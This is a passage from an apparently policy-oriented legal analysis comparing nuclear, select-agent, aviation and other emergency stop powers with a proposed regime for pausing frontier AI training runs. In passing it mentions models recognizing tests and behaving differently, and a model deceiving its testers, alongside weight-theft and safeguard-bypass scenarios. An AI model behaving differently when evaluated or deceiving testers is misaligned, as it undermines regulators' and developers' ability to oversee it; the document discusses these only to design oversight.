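- Suspension covers the whole laboratory and requires an imminent danger to safety or security. The laboratory may keep its agents in secure storage.
- Revocation is for a laboratory that is unwilling or unable to comply, so that it threatens safety or can't even store its agents securely.

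A 2020 copy of the Federal Select Agent Program's scale includes examples that appear to call for suspension. Some involve actual harm, such as a release that infects someone, but others involve none, such as giving a restricted person access, refusing an inspection without good reason or having no responsible official.

Few findings come close to that level. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* (2023) counted 2,676 regulatory failings in 742 inspections from 2019 to 2022. It rated 75% low, 20% moderate and 5% serious. Only 28, about 1%, required immediate action. Serious findings fell from 56 in 2019 to 12 in 2022, but the program warned that some changes might reflect the shift to remote inspections, which concentrate on documents.

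Even a suspension can take weeks. USDA's *Suspension of Registration* (2021) is a letter to a laboratory that inspectors had visited from January 19 to 22 of that year. It cites failures under seven sections of the regulations, including those on security, biosafety, training and records. The program sent its inspection report on February 1 and suspended the registration on February 19, four weeks after the inspection ended.

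### Candidate triggers for AI training

The loss of a required safeguard would be the easiest AI trigger to make automatic. A license could require working access logs, approval by two people before anyone copies the weights, and a cap on how fast data can leave the training cluster. A thief could copy a model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each (2 terabytes), in 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits a second. If the cap failed, the license could give the developer four hours to restore it, after which the developer would have to pause the run and lock the checkpoints. The deadlines could be short because pausing a run creates no physical hazard like the loss of feedwater.

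Software can easily check whether such a control is switched on, but measuring how well it works is harder. Unlike a reactor's pumps, the control faces opponents who keep looking for new ways to defeat it. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, worked against one reported technique, but that gives a regulator little evidence of how well it would work against techniques nobody has tried yet.

A security breach is harder still to measure, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place. A developer can detect unusual access or traffic, but a skilled intruder may go unnoticed for months. If a statute required proof of theft before a stop, the stop would often come too late. Under the select agent scale, an imminent risk of theft is enough, which avoids this problem. Even then, stopping the run would protect only what the thief had not yet taken.

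A license could require the developer to test checkpoints for dangerous abilities during the run and stop if a model scored above a set limit, for example on tasks relevant to making a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes already run such tests in 2026. A high score is good evidence of the ability tested, although a model that answers exam questions well may not be able to guide a novice through laboratory work. A low score is weaker evidence, because better prompts, better tools or a little more training may bring out abilities that the testers missed, and models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. The government would therefore have to set the limit well below the level that worries it.

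Testing also takes time. A three-day set of tests would take as long as a quarter of a 12-day run on 100,000 Blackwell chips. If training continued during the tests, the results would apply to an earlier version of the model. One remedy, suggested by nuclear practice, is to treat a test as failed if the developer has not finished it by a set point.

A graded system would work better for evaluating developers than individual training runs. In an example in the NRC's manual, the agency took about three months to settle one finding, and many training runs would be over by then. An AI agency could use a developer's record across several runs to decide whether to let the developer start another. But it could not yet assign colors by numerical risk, as the NRC does, because AI has no comparable history of failures for estimating probabilities. Descriptive categories like the select agent program's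 would be more realistic.

A fixed list of triggers would miss dangers nobody foresaw, so Congress would probably also want a general ground like the one in section 186, allowing the agency to stop a run it would not have approved had it known the facts. That requires a clear standard for approval. The NRC has worked out what adequate protection means over decades of rules and cases, while an AI agency would start with almost nothing. Congress would also need to decide whether cost counts. If it copied the nuclear standard and courts followed the 1987 ruling, a developer nine-tenths of the way through an expensive run could not avoid a stop by citing the money it had already spent.

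## How an emergency stop order works, from first report to restart

When NRC officials believe they have grounds to stop a licensee, they issue an order. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, which the agency last amended in March 2026, sets out a single procedure for suspending, revoking or changing a license. The power formally belongs to the Commission, the five-member body that heads the NRC, but senior staff also use it. In 1987 the agency's top staff official issued the order that closed Peach Bottom, and in 2002 the head of its reactor office signed security orders that each applied to many companies.

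The procedure also covers unlicensed people who fall under the NRC's jurisdiction. An AI statute would likewise need to cover data center owners who rent chips to developers, because the owner could stop a training run even if the developer refused.

### What an order must contain

An NRC order must state:

- the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts that justify it
- the action the NRC proposes
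- the deadline for a written answer under oath, usually 20 days
- the licensee's right to demand a hearing, and the issues the hearing would cover
- the date on which the order takes effect.

In its answer, the licensee must admit or deny each allegation and explain why the NRC should not have issued the order. It can instead consent to the order, giving up its right to a hearing and to challenge the order in court. Companies sometimes do this to settle a case. In 2002 Exelon and AmerGen, which together held 21 reactor licenses, admitted to illegal discrimination against a worker who had raised safety concerns. They accepted an order requiring them to retrain their managers, and the NRC imposed no fine, according to the Federal Register (2002). When a licensee consents, the NRC also does not have to satisfy its backfit rule.

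A licensee can usually contest an order before it takes effect. The NRC can make an order take effect immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was willful, but it must give its reasons. The agency can therefore act at once against a company that broke the rules on purpose, even if nobody is in immediate danger.

A licensee can ask the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, to remove the order's immediate effect, but it must produce evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC staff has five days to respond and must persuade the officer that adequate evidence supports the order. The officer can't put the order on hold while considering the request. Even if the officer rules for the licensee, the order stays in force until the commissioners take up the matter. The NRC added this challenge to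 the rule in 1992, so the owner of Peach Bottom did not have it.

### Peach Bottom: a week from the report to the order

In the 1980s, Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors, Units 2 and 3, at the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station in Pennsylvania. Its record was poor. In *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted eight notices of violation and $485,000 in penalties between 1970 and 1987. In June 1986 the NRC proposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors, and its top staff official wrote to the company's chairman about the operators' complacency.

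NRC inspectors had seen little sign of the sleeping. In June 1985 one of them found an operator sitting at the control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had only been trying to make the inspector think he was asleep. *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987) recorded an unconfirmed claim, passed on by the company's lawyer, that an operator twice had to wake a sleeping inspector.

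On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a report that operators at a nuclear plant were sleeping on duty. Investigators confirmed it, and on March 31 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The NRC (1987) notified every reactor owner that control room staff, including some shift supervisors, had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. It also found that the plant's managers either knew about it or should have known.

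The order took effect as soon as the NRC issued it. Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling, and the company had 36 hours to bring Unit 3 to cold shutdown. That is only slightly less than the 37 hours that a reactor's technical specifications typically allow after an ordinary equipment failure.

Thomas Murley, the head of the NRC's reactor office, explained the legal reasoning to Maryland's congressional delegation in February 1988. The company's history showed that its operators were unwilling or unable to follow the rules and that its managers had failed to correct the operators. The NRC therefore no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. It concluded from this, without estimating how likely an accident was, that continued operation was an immediate threat to the public.

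The NRC also acted on preliminary evidence. Its investigators finished their report in December 1987, more than eight months after the order. The full investigation supported the first findings and added to them. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) told the commissioners that operators had also played video games and had at times left the control room area unattended. If the law had required a completed investigation first, the company could have kept running Unit 3 with the same crews for most of 1987.

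### Two years to restart

NRC's *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989) lists the order's requirements. Philadelphia Electric had to keep both units in cold shutdown and explain how it would follow the rules during the shutdown. It also had to produce a comprehensive plan for safe operation before it could propose restarting either unit. The NRC's regional administrator could relax these requirements. The company dealt with the first two requirements within a week, but the plan took much longer.

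Philadelphia Electric Company submitted the first version of its restart plan in August 1987. The company blamed poor leadership at the plant, slow training of replacement operators, an outdated station culture and headquarters' slowness to see how serious the problems were. According to NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the NRC staff replied in October that the plan did not address the company's inability to find and fix its own problems or show how the proposed changes would remove the causes. The staff stopped reviewing the plan until the company revised it.

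The company then reorganized its nuclear business. In January 1988 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, reported on the restart issues to the company's board. The chairman and the president retired in March. Under new leaders, the company submitted another revision of its plan in April. The plan now traced nine failings that the order had identified to four root causes and set out the work needed to correct each. The NRC accepted it in October 1988, eighteen months after the shutdown.

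Even with an accepted plan, the company could not yet restart the reactors. The NRC sent a team to check whether the company had made the changes, and a commissioner visited in March 1989. According to notes from the visit, about half of the new managers came from outside the company, and it had begun promoting people for performance instead of seniority. The commissioner worried that four of the six shift managers were due to move to other jobs within six to ten months, when both reactors would have only just returned to service. That month, the NRC also added limits on operators' working hours to the plant's licenses.

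On April 26, 1989, the regional administrator allowed Unit 2 to run at up to 35% of full power. The company still had to show that its changes worked in a running plant before the NRC would fully release it from the order. Murley had told the Maryland delegation that inspectors would watch the startup around the clock and that the company would need NRC permission to go beyond certain points. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, Unit 2 stayed shut until May 22, 1989, and Unit 3 until December 11.

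The NRC took one week to stop the plant, but the first reactor did not restart for almost 26 months, partly because the company used the shutdown to refit the control room and replace pipes in Unit 3. The NRC also had no clear criteria for restart when the shutdown began. The General Accounting Office found the agency's actions reasonable but recommended that it adopt such criteria, because without them a company has difficulty knowing how much improvement is enough.

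### The penalties and the cost of the shutdown

In August 1988, well over a year after the order, the NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine against Philadelphia Electric and fined 33 current and former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* called the company's fine the largest in the agency's history. Philadelphia Electric decided not to contest it. The NRC had never before fined individual operators.

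The NRC considered revoking the operators' licenses but decided against it, because the operators had gone through retraining and mostly admitted what they had done, and because it thought management bore much of the blame. It also wanted to keep people who knew the plant. The shift superintendents, who had supervised the crews, still lost their licenses because the company removed them from licensed work.

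The shutdown cost far more than the fines. Philadelphia Electric reported shutdown costs of $58 million for 1987, or roughly $210,000 a day, so the record penalty equaled about six days of shutdown costs. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) put the cost of replacement electricity for April 1987 at $5.85 million and did not let the company charge customers for it. The commission also made the company prove that customers should bear any of the later costs, and the company had already said it would not charge them for replacement power due solely to the NRC's order. A developer whose training run stops would have no regulated customers to charge, but it would still pay for idle chips, which would probably matter more to it than a million-dollar fine.

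### Orders for a whole class of licensees

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC wanted to tighten security at many sites at once, though it had no violation to allege against most of them. Its *Order Modifying Licenses*, dated May 23, 2002, went to every company with a power reactor in decommissioning, the process of taking a closed reactor apart. An order dated October 3 imposed security measures on every licensee that shipped spent nuclear fuel. Both orders took effect immediately.

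The NRC based the orders on the threat of terrorism, which it could do because the procedure does not require a violation. It acknowledged that the companies' security was already adequate, including what they had added in response to its earlier advisories, but it issued the orders to make security measures compulsory and consistent. The orders applied even where they conflicted with NRC regulations.

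Under the May order, each company had to start on the new measures at once and finish by November 22. It had 20 days to submit a schedule and identify any measure it could not carry out, did not need, or expected to make its site less safe. The head of the reactor office could then relax a requirement for good cause. The NRC bound every company first and dealt with individual circumstances afterwards, which is much faster than preparing a separate order for each site.

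Neither order shut anything down. The October order came closer to doing so, because after November 2 a licensee ordinarily could not send a shipment until it had the new measures in place. The measures were in confidential attachments, and the published version of the order left out the license numbers.

An AI agency would want the same kind of power if, for example, researchers found a flaw in software that every large training cluster uses. The agency could then order each developer to fix the flaw or pause, without having to prove that any of them had done something wrong. It would also need a way to keep the details confidential until the developers had fixed the flaw.

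### Suspending a laboratory

The Federal Select Agent Program suspends a laboratory by letter. Two letters from early 2021 are public, with the laboratories' names redacted. The February 19 letter followed an inspection. The March 11 letter, from the USDA, followed two years of reports from the laboratory itself that its vials of select agents did not match its records. After each incident, the laboratory's responsible official had assured the program in writing that staff had been retrained. When the discrepancies continued, the program concluded that the problem was systemic.

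Two division directors signed the letter, one from CDC and one from the Department of Agriculture. It took effect the same day, and the laboratory had to stop all work with select agents on receiving it. By March 18, the laboratory had to attest that the work had ceased and that its agents were in secure storage. The one exception was a count of every vial, which had to go ahead during the suspension because secure storage means little if the laboratory doesn't know what it is storing.

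The letter also listed what the laboratory had to do before the program would consider restoring its registration. Besides counting every vial, the laboratory had to rewrite its inventory procedures, train everyone with access to follow them, and involve the responsible official more closely in checking the stock. The program could inspect the laboratory before deciding. The laboratory had until August 11, five months after the suspension. If it missed the deadline, the program could revoke the registration, and the laboratory would have to destroy its agents or transfer them to a registered facility.

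A suspended laboratory has 30 days to appeal in writing, but it may not resume work while it waits for an answer. In its letter of February 19, the USDA allowed the laboratory to continue only diagnostic work, as long as it met the terms of the diagnostic exemption.

Peach Bottom took much longer to restart than the laboratory, partly because its problem was harder to diagnose. The program knew what was wrong with the laboratory's inventory, so it could list the repairs and set a date for them. The NRC knew that operators were asleep but not why the company had tolerated it, so it made the company work out the causes. AI regulators would face both situations. If a developer failed to keep access logs, the agency could specify the repair. But a list of repairs would be of little use if a model deceived its testers and the developer couldn't explain why, because the developer would first have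 to find the cause.

### What must continue during a stop

An activity that has stopped can still be dangerous. Perez describes the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in which the lead locomotive of a parked crude oil train caught fire. Firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. But the engine had been maintaining pressure in the air brakes, which slowly leaked away, and the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train. It rolled downhill into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. A stop order therefore has to specify a safe state, a condition in which the activity can remain without causing harm, and somebody has to maintain that state.

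A reactor under a stop order is usually put into cold shutdown. The fuel continues to give off heat after the chain reaction ends, so the plant still needs cooling and qualified operators. At Peach Bottom, the NRC had to rely on a company it had just lost confidence in, which is why the order required the company to explain separately how it would follow the rules during cold shutdown.

The NRC could also relax some requirements because the reactors were in cold shutdown. In September 1987 the company wanted a new operations superintendent to start work before passing the exam for a senior operator's license at Peach Bottom. Martin (1987), in *Organization for Conduct of Plant Operations While in Cold Shutdown Condition*, sent the company amendments that allowed this only while the reactors remained cold. Several members of the public objected, and the NRC staff answered that it was not deciding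 anything about restart by approving the amendments.

A laboratory's safe state is secure storage, but the pathogens remain alive in the freezer and could still be stolen. That makes it the closer model for AI, where a paused run leaves checkpoints that someone could copy. An order to pause training would have to keep the security staff and access logs in place, just as the March letter allowed the vial count. It might also let the developer test the latest checkpoint if the reason for the stop was uncertainty about what the model could do. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully specified what must be preserved or when operation may resume.

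### Who decides when work can resume

In both regimes the agency that ordered the stop also decides when it ends, and the operator must show that it has fixed the problem. This makes sense for safety, since the agency knows why it acted, but it gives officials little reason to hurry. If they approve a restart and something goes wrong, they will get the blame, while the company bears most of the cost of waiting. The Peach Bottom order had no end date, and the August deadline in the March letter applied only to the laboratory.

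The NRC partly made up for this by involving others in its decision. It and the company held nine meetings where the public could comment on the restart. Maryland and Pennsylvania also reviewed the plan, and Murley promised that the staff would present its findings to the commissioners before the plant restarted. These steps made the decision more credible but probably also slower.

Delay would do more damage to a training run than to a power plant. Peach Bottom could sell the same electricity in 1989 as in 1987. If Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress holds, a competitor could match the paused model after 26 months with about a ninth of the original compute. The developer would most likely abandon the run long before then. A stop meant to be temporary could become permanent in practice, so an AI statute would have good reason to set a deadline for the agency's restart decision as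 well as for the developer's repairs.

### Three other ways to stop dangerous work

Other federal laws divide the power differently, and workplace safety inspectors have the least of it. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can warn the employer and workers and recommend legal action, but only a federal court can order the work to stop, at the Secretary of Labor's request. Any such order must allow a shutdown "in a safe and orderly manner", as Perez notes. The employer doesn't have to stop until a judge rules, but the danger may continue while the government's lawyers prepare the case. An AI agency using this design would need a judge who could understand technical evidence within hours or days.

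The Clean Air Act combines the two approaches. The Environmental Protection Agency normally has to sue to stop pollution that endangers the public. If a lawsuit isn't practicable, it can issue its own order for up to sixty days, but it must go to court to extend the order. The same design for AI would let an agency act at once but require a judge's approval for a longer pause. Sixty days is five times as long as the 12-day run on 100,000 Blackwell chips described earlier. But the developer could keep its checkpoint and resume on the sixty-first day, so the agency would have to use the time to finish its investigation or prepare its case.

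The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an entire type of aircraft. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second of two fatal crashes. The order took effect immediately, although planes already in the air could complete their flights. The FAA acted before investigators had established the cause, but later than the other major aviation regulators, including China's on March 11 and Europe's on March 12. This suggests that an agency with the legal power to act will not necessarily use it quickly.

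The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had to change the flight control software, and pilots needed new training. The FAA then required operators to make specified corrections to each plane before it flew again, so an airline could return its fleet to service one aircraft at a time. If several developers shared a flaw, an AI agency could similarly pause all the affected runs and let each one resume once its developer had fixed the flaw.

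## Hearings, court review and constitutional limits

A company under a stop order can fix the problem and ask to restart, or it can challenge the order. Under both regimes, it ordinarily has to stay stopped during the challenge. Outsiders who want the agency to issue a stop order have far fewer rights. An AI statute would also face constitutional objections that reactor owners and laboratories seldom raise.

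### Challenging an NRC order

A licensee that demands a hearing appears before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, whose judges work for the NRC but separately from the staff who issue orders. The full hearing can take years, so a licensee that needs faster relief will first file the motion to lift the order's immediate effect.

The NRC staff can defeat that motion with limited evidence. NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), which proposed the procedure, compared the standard to the probable cause police need to make an arrest. The staff would need only trustworthy information that would convince a reasonably cautious person. An NRC official who had not seen the events could supply it in a sworn statement, and the presiding officer would not weigh it against the company's evidence. According to NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015),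 a licensing board described a similar test in 2005. The staff needed "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant) evidence" that the licensee had violated a requirement, and that the violation was willful or posed a risk requiring immediate action.

The presiding officer can call live witnesses, but the rule in the eCFR bars subpoenas and discovery, the process by which each side obtains the other's documents, so the company must rely on evidence it already holds. The NRC expects a ruling within about 15 days, which is a short wait for a reactor that will run for decades but a long one for an AI developer whose entire training run may last 12 days.

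At the full hearing the staff must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, that is, show that it is more likely true than not. By then the order may already have had most of its effect. In January 2006 the NRC barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant, from the nuclear industry for five years, effective immediately. It accused him of deliberately helping to give the agency false information. A jury convicted him in a parallel criminal case, but it could have done so on the ground that he deliberately avoided learning the truth, while the NRC's rule required actual knowledge. The licensing board therefore had to decide for itself what he knew. It ruled in his favor in August 2009, more than three and a half years into the ban.

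A licensee that loses before the board can ask the commissioners to review the decision, and then has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. It can go to court sooner if it challenges only the order's immediate effect, because the NRC treats a ruling that upholds immediate effect as final on that issue. The judges decide whether the agency acted arbitrarily or without enough evidence. They can also stay the order, after considering whether the licensee is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, and how a stay would affect other people and the public.

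Courts defer considerably to the NRC on technical questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". A new AI agency would often make such predictions, but it would have to show that it had the expertise.

### Challenging a laboratory's suspension

A suspended laboratory has no right to a hearing before an administrative judge. It has 30 days to submit a written appeal, stating the facts it relies on, to the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture, whichever regulates it. A person who has lost access to select agents has 180 days to appeal.

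The department's decision on the appeal is final. The laboratory can then sue in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The judge normally considers only the evidence the department had. The laboratory would need a preliminary injunction to resume work before the case ends, and to get one it must show much the same things as a reactor owner seeking a stay.

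The select agent statute also lets both the agency and the court consider information without showing it to the laboratory if disclosure could compromise national security or a law enforcement investigation. Congress might want a similar rule for AI, since a developer's opponents could use a detailed account of a security flaw. But the developer would have trouble answering an accusation it could not read, a problem the June 2026 letter to Anthropic also raised.

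### Why the government can stop first and hold the hearing later

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, which ordinarily means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has long made an exception for urgent dangers. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The warehouse refused, and the city stopped its deliveries. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry was frozen and would keep until a hearing. The Court still allowed the city to seize and destroy such food before any hearing, since the owner could sue for damages if the inspectors were wrong.

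Pausing training before a hearing is easier to justify than destroying food, such as the frozen poultry, because a pause leaves the developer's checkpoints intact. An order to delete the checkpoints would be harder to justify without a hearing, because locking them up would contain much of the danger.

Courts now usually weigh three considerations, which the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

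- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the procedure will produce a mistake, and how far more procedure would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of that extra procedure.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is the closest Supreme Court precedent for a stop power. Congress had required federal inspectors to halt a coal mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public. The Court upheld the power, noting that the statute gave inspectors specific standards to apply and gave mine operators a prompt hearing afterwards and an answer within five days if they requested temporary relief.

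The hearing must still be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing because it had an expert's test result. But the state's law violated due process because it gave officials up to 30 days after a hearing to reach a decision, so he could have served the whole suspension before learning whether he deserved it. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days to review the suspension of a bank president, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him.

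The principle also covers nuclear licensees. Advanced Medical Systems, an Ohio company, serviced cobalt-60 cancer treatment machines. In October 1986 the NRC suspended that work, effective immediately, because of evidence that people without the required training or authorization were doing it. The company contested the order for almost nine years. The Commission upheld it in 1994, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let that decision stand in *Advanced Medical Systems v. NRC* (1995).

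A stop power over AI training would probably pass this test if it required specific evidence of danger and gave the developer a quick hearing. The hearing would have to be faster than the NRC's. Mark and Scher also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A developer whose run had been approved would have a stronger claim to a hearing than one that had only applied.

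### Six years to restart Three Mile Island Unit 1

Hearings can also prolong a shutdown. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was shut for refueling when Unit 2 partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Unit 1 was undamaged, but that July the NRC ordered its owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut until the agency had held public hearings on whether the company could run it safely.

The licensing board began the hearings in October 1980 and ruled for a restart with conditions in two 1981 decisions. It then had to reopen the case because some operators had cheated on their licensing exams. In 1984 the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over false leak measurements at Unit 2, which raised further doubts about its honesty. Both the proceedings and corrosion delayed the restart. In late 1981 workers found thousands of corroded steam generator tubes, and the plant could not have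 run until the company repaired them.

A local group, People Against Nuclear Energy, also went to court, arguing that the NRC had to study how a restart would affect the mental health of people who had lived through the accident. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 1982, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it the next year. The Court held that environmental law required the agency to study the effects of changes to the physical environment, and that fear of another accident was too remote from any such change.

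The NRC's commissioners voted four to one in May 1985 to let Three Mile Island Unit 1 restart. Litigation kept it shut for four more months, until the Supreme Court refused to intervene, and it restarted on October 3, 1985. The shutdown had lasted more than six years, nearly three times as long as the one at Peach Bottom Unit 2, where the NRC held no trial-type hearing on the restart.

The long process revealed facts about the company's management that a purely technical review might have missed. But if every AI restart required a formal hearing, most paused training runs would end up cancelled. A statute could instead require the agency to publish its reasons and take comments before a restart, and reserve full hearings for developers that object to its decision.

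### How outsiders ask for a stop

The Atomic Energy Act gives anyone whose interests a license proceeding may affect the right to a hearing, but this right is narrower than it appears. In 1982 the NRC ordered the owner of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts to improve its management. The state's attorney general, Francis Bellotti, wanted stronger measures and asked for a hearing. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC could limit the hearing to whether it should have issued that order, so someone who thought the order too weak had no right to take part.

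The court pointed such people to the NRC's petition process under section 2.206 of the agency's rules. Anyone can file a petition without showing a personal stake. It must specify the action requested and the facts supporting it, and under NRC guidance, general opposition to nuclear power is not a valid ground.

Few petitioners to the NRC get what they ask for. Ginsberg (2018), in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, counted 412 petitions since 1975, of which the NRC granted 95 at least in part. It denied another 51 but took some action on the subject, and denied the remaining 266 outright. Ginsberg, then general counsel of the nuclear industry's trade association, concluded that 35% of petitions had led to action and argued that the number of orders issued was a poor measure of the process.

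That percentage makes the process look more powerful than it is. In a June 2012 *Memorandum and Order*, an NRC Licensing Board rebuked the agency's staff for similar counting. The board had asked for every petition that had won substantive relief. The staff listed 142 of 387 decisions, including many in which it had done nothing of substance. It had granted only two petitions in full. One of these, about antitrust conditions at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, led only to an order for the company to file a report. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that none of the 38 petitions filed from fiscal year 2013 to 2016 had led to an order. It recommended clearer criteria for reviewing and rejecting petitions.

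Petitions are also slow. In October 1994 the Maryland Safe Energy Coalition asked the NRC to shut both Peach Bottom reactors immediately, citing flammable cable insulation, cracks around the core of Unit 3 and an hour in which neither reactor had emergency cooling water. The NRC treated the group's press release as a petition. It rejected the insulation claim in April 1996 and the rest that June, 20 months after the request, according to NRC's *Issuance of Final Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1996). The commissioners could then review the decision on their own initiative within 25 days, but the group had no right to ask them to.

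Courts rarely help petitioners when an agency refuses to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges ordinarily may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because the agency must choose how to use limited resources. It left exceptions for statutes that give the agency clear instructions and, possibly, for an agency that abandons its duties. Appeals courts have applied the ruling to 2.206 petitions. After September 11, 2001, the environmental group Riverkeeper asked the NRC to shut the Indian Point plant north of New York City until it had better security. The NRC refused, and in *Riverkeeper v. Collins* (2004) the Second Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction to review the refusal.

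Outsiders can instead oppose a license before the NRC grants it, but the Supreme Court has limited their access to court there too. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowner challenged a license to store spent nuclear fuel in the state. The Court ruled six to three that only a party to the NRC's proceeding could sue. Texas had only submitted comments, and the NRC had refused to admit the landowner as a party. The landowner could challenge that refusal in court, but not the license.

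The NRC is also speeding up these hearings. Under a rule it completed in October 2026, it aims to finish most contested license cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start once the agency admits a disputed issue, without waiting for the staff to finish its technical review. The law firm Pillsbury found that the March proposal left the tests for getting a hearing largely unchanged but significantly altered the filing deadlines. Faster hearings help applicants but give opponents less time to find experts.

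If Congress copied these rules for AI, an agency that was too friendly to developers could ignore a well-supported warning, and nobody could make it act. But if anyone could sue to halt a training run, competitors could use lawsuits to delay each other. Congress could instead require the agency to answer serious warnings within days, particularly those from a developer's own employees, and let a court review whether the agency had considered the evidence, without having to decide whether the run was safe.

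### A blanket moratorium in court

A stop that covers a whole industry can face a different challenge. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Department responded with a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and Hornbeck, which supplied vessels to the rigs, sued.

In *Hornbeck v. Salazar* (2010), a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the moratorium. Perez quotes him calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, without explaining why. It had also weakened its case with a safety report that wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the six-month ban.

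The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded the companies more than $500,000 in legal fees. The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt ruling because the judge's injunction had covered only the first moratorium, not the department's power to issue another. Although the companies had won an injunction, most of the drilling still stopped. The second moratorium ended in October 2010.

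The moratorium's economic damage is harder to establish because the spill itself and slower permitting afterwards also hurt the industry. Perez cites a law review article that puts the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, but a federal study in September 2010 estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000.

An AI agency that halted every run above 10^26 operations after one developer's accident would risk the same result as in *Hornbeck*. It would need to explain what the other runs had in common with the failed one, such as the same training method or the same unreliable test. But the judge in *Hornbeck* was reviewing an agency's reasoning. If Congress banned unlicensed training, as it banned unlicensed reactors, a developer could not challenge the ban as poorly reasoned and would have to argue that it was unconstitutional.

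### Whether training a model is speech

Developers could argue that requiring a license to train a model means requiring a license to speak. Engineers express ideas in training code, and the model they build produces text. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court wrote that creating and distributing information counts as speech under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which forbid speech before it happens. The government has to show that a publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage before blocking it on national security grounds.

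The Atomic Energy Act's one famous case of this kind began in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The act treats such information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article because the possible harm was so extreme. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. No higher court ruled on the decision, so the case is weak precedent for either side.

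The *Progressive* case concerned publication. Nobody has persuaded a court that the ban on unlicensed reactors violates free speech, although engineers express ideas in designing reactors. A halt to computation resembles that ban. A rule that stopped researchers from publishing a training method would resemble the *Progressive* case, and Mark and Scher expect such rules to face the much harder free-speech test.

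*Bernstein v. Department of State* gives developers better support. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a license first. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999 because programmers use source code to communicate with each other. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the ruling never became binding. The panel had also limited its holding to source code, which people can read. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms for the same reason, but not weights, which are machine instructions that no person can read as an argument.

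A developer could answer that distinction by arguing that a government that may not ban a newspaper may not ban its printing press either. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983) because it singled out the press. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), however, the Court allowed New York to close a bookstore where prostitution was taking place. The owner sold protected books, but the state was enforcing a general health law against conduct that had nothing to do with them. The outcome for AI would depend heavily on whether a judge saw the license as a safety rule for a dangerous process or as a burden aimed at machines that produce language.

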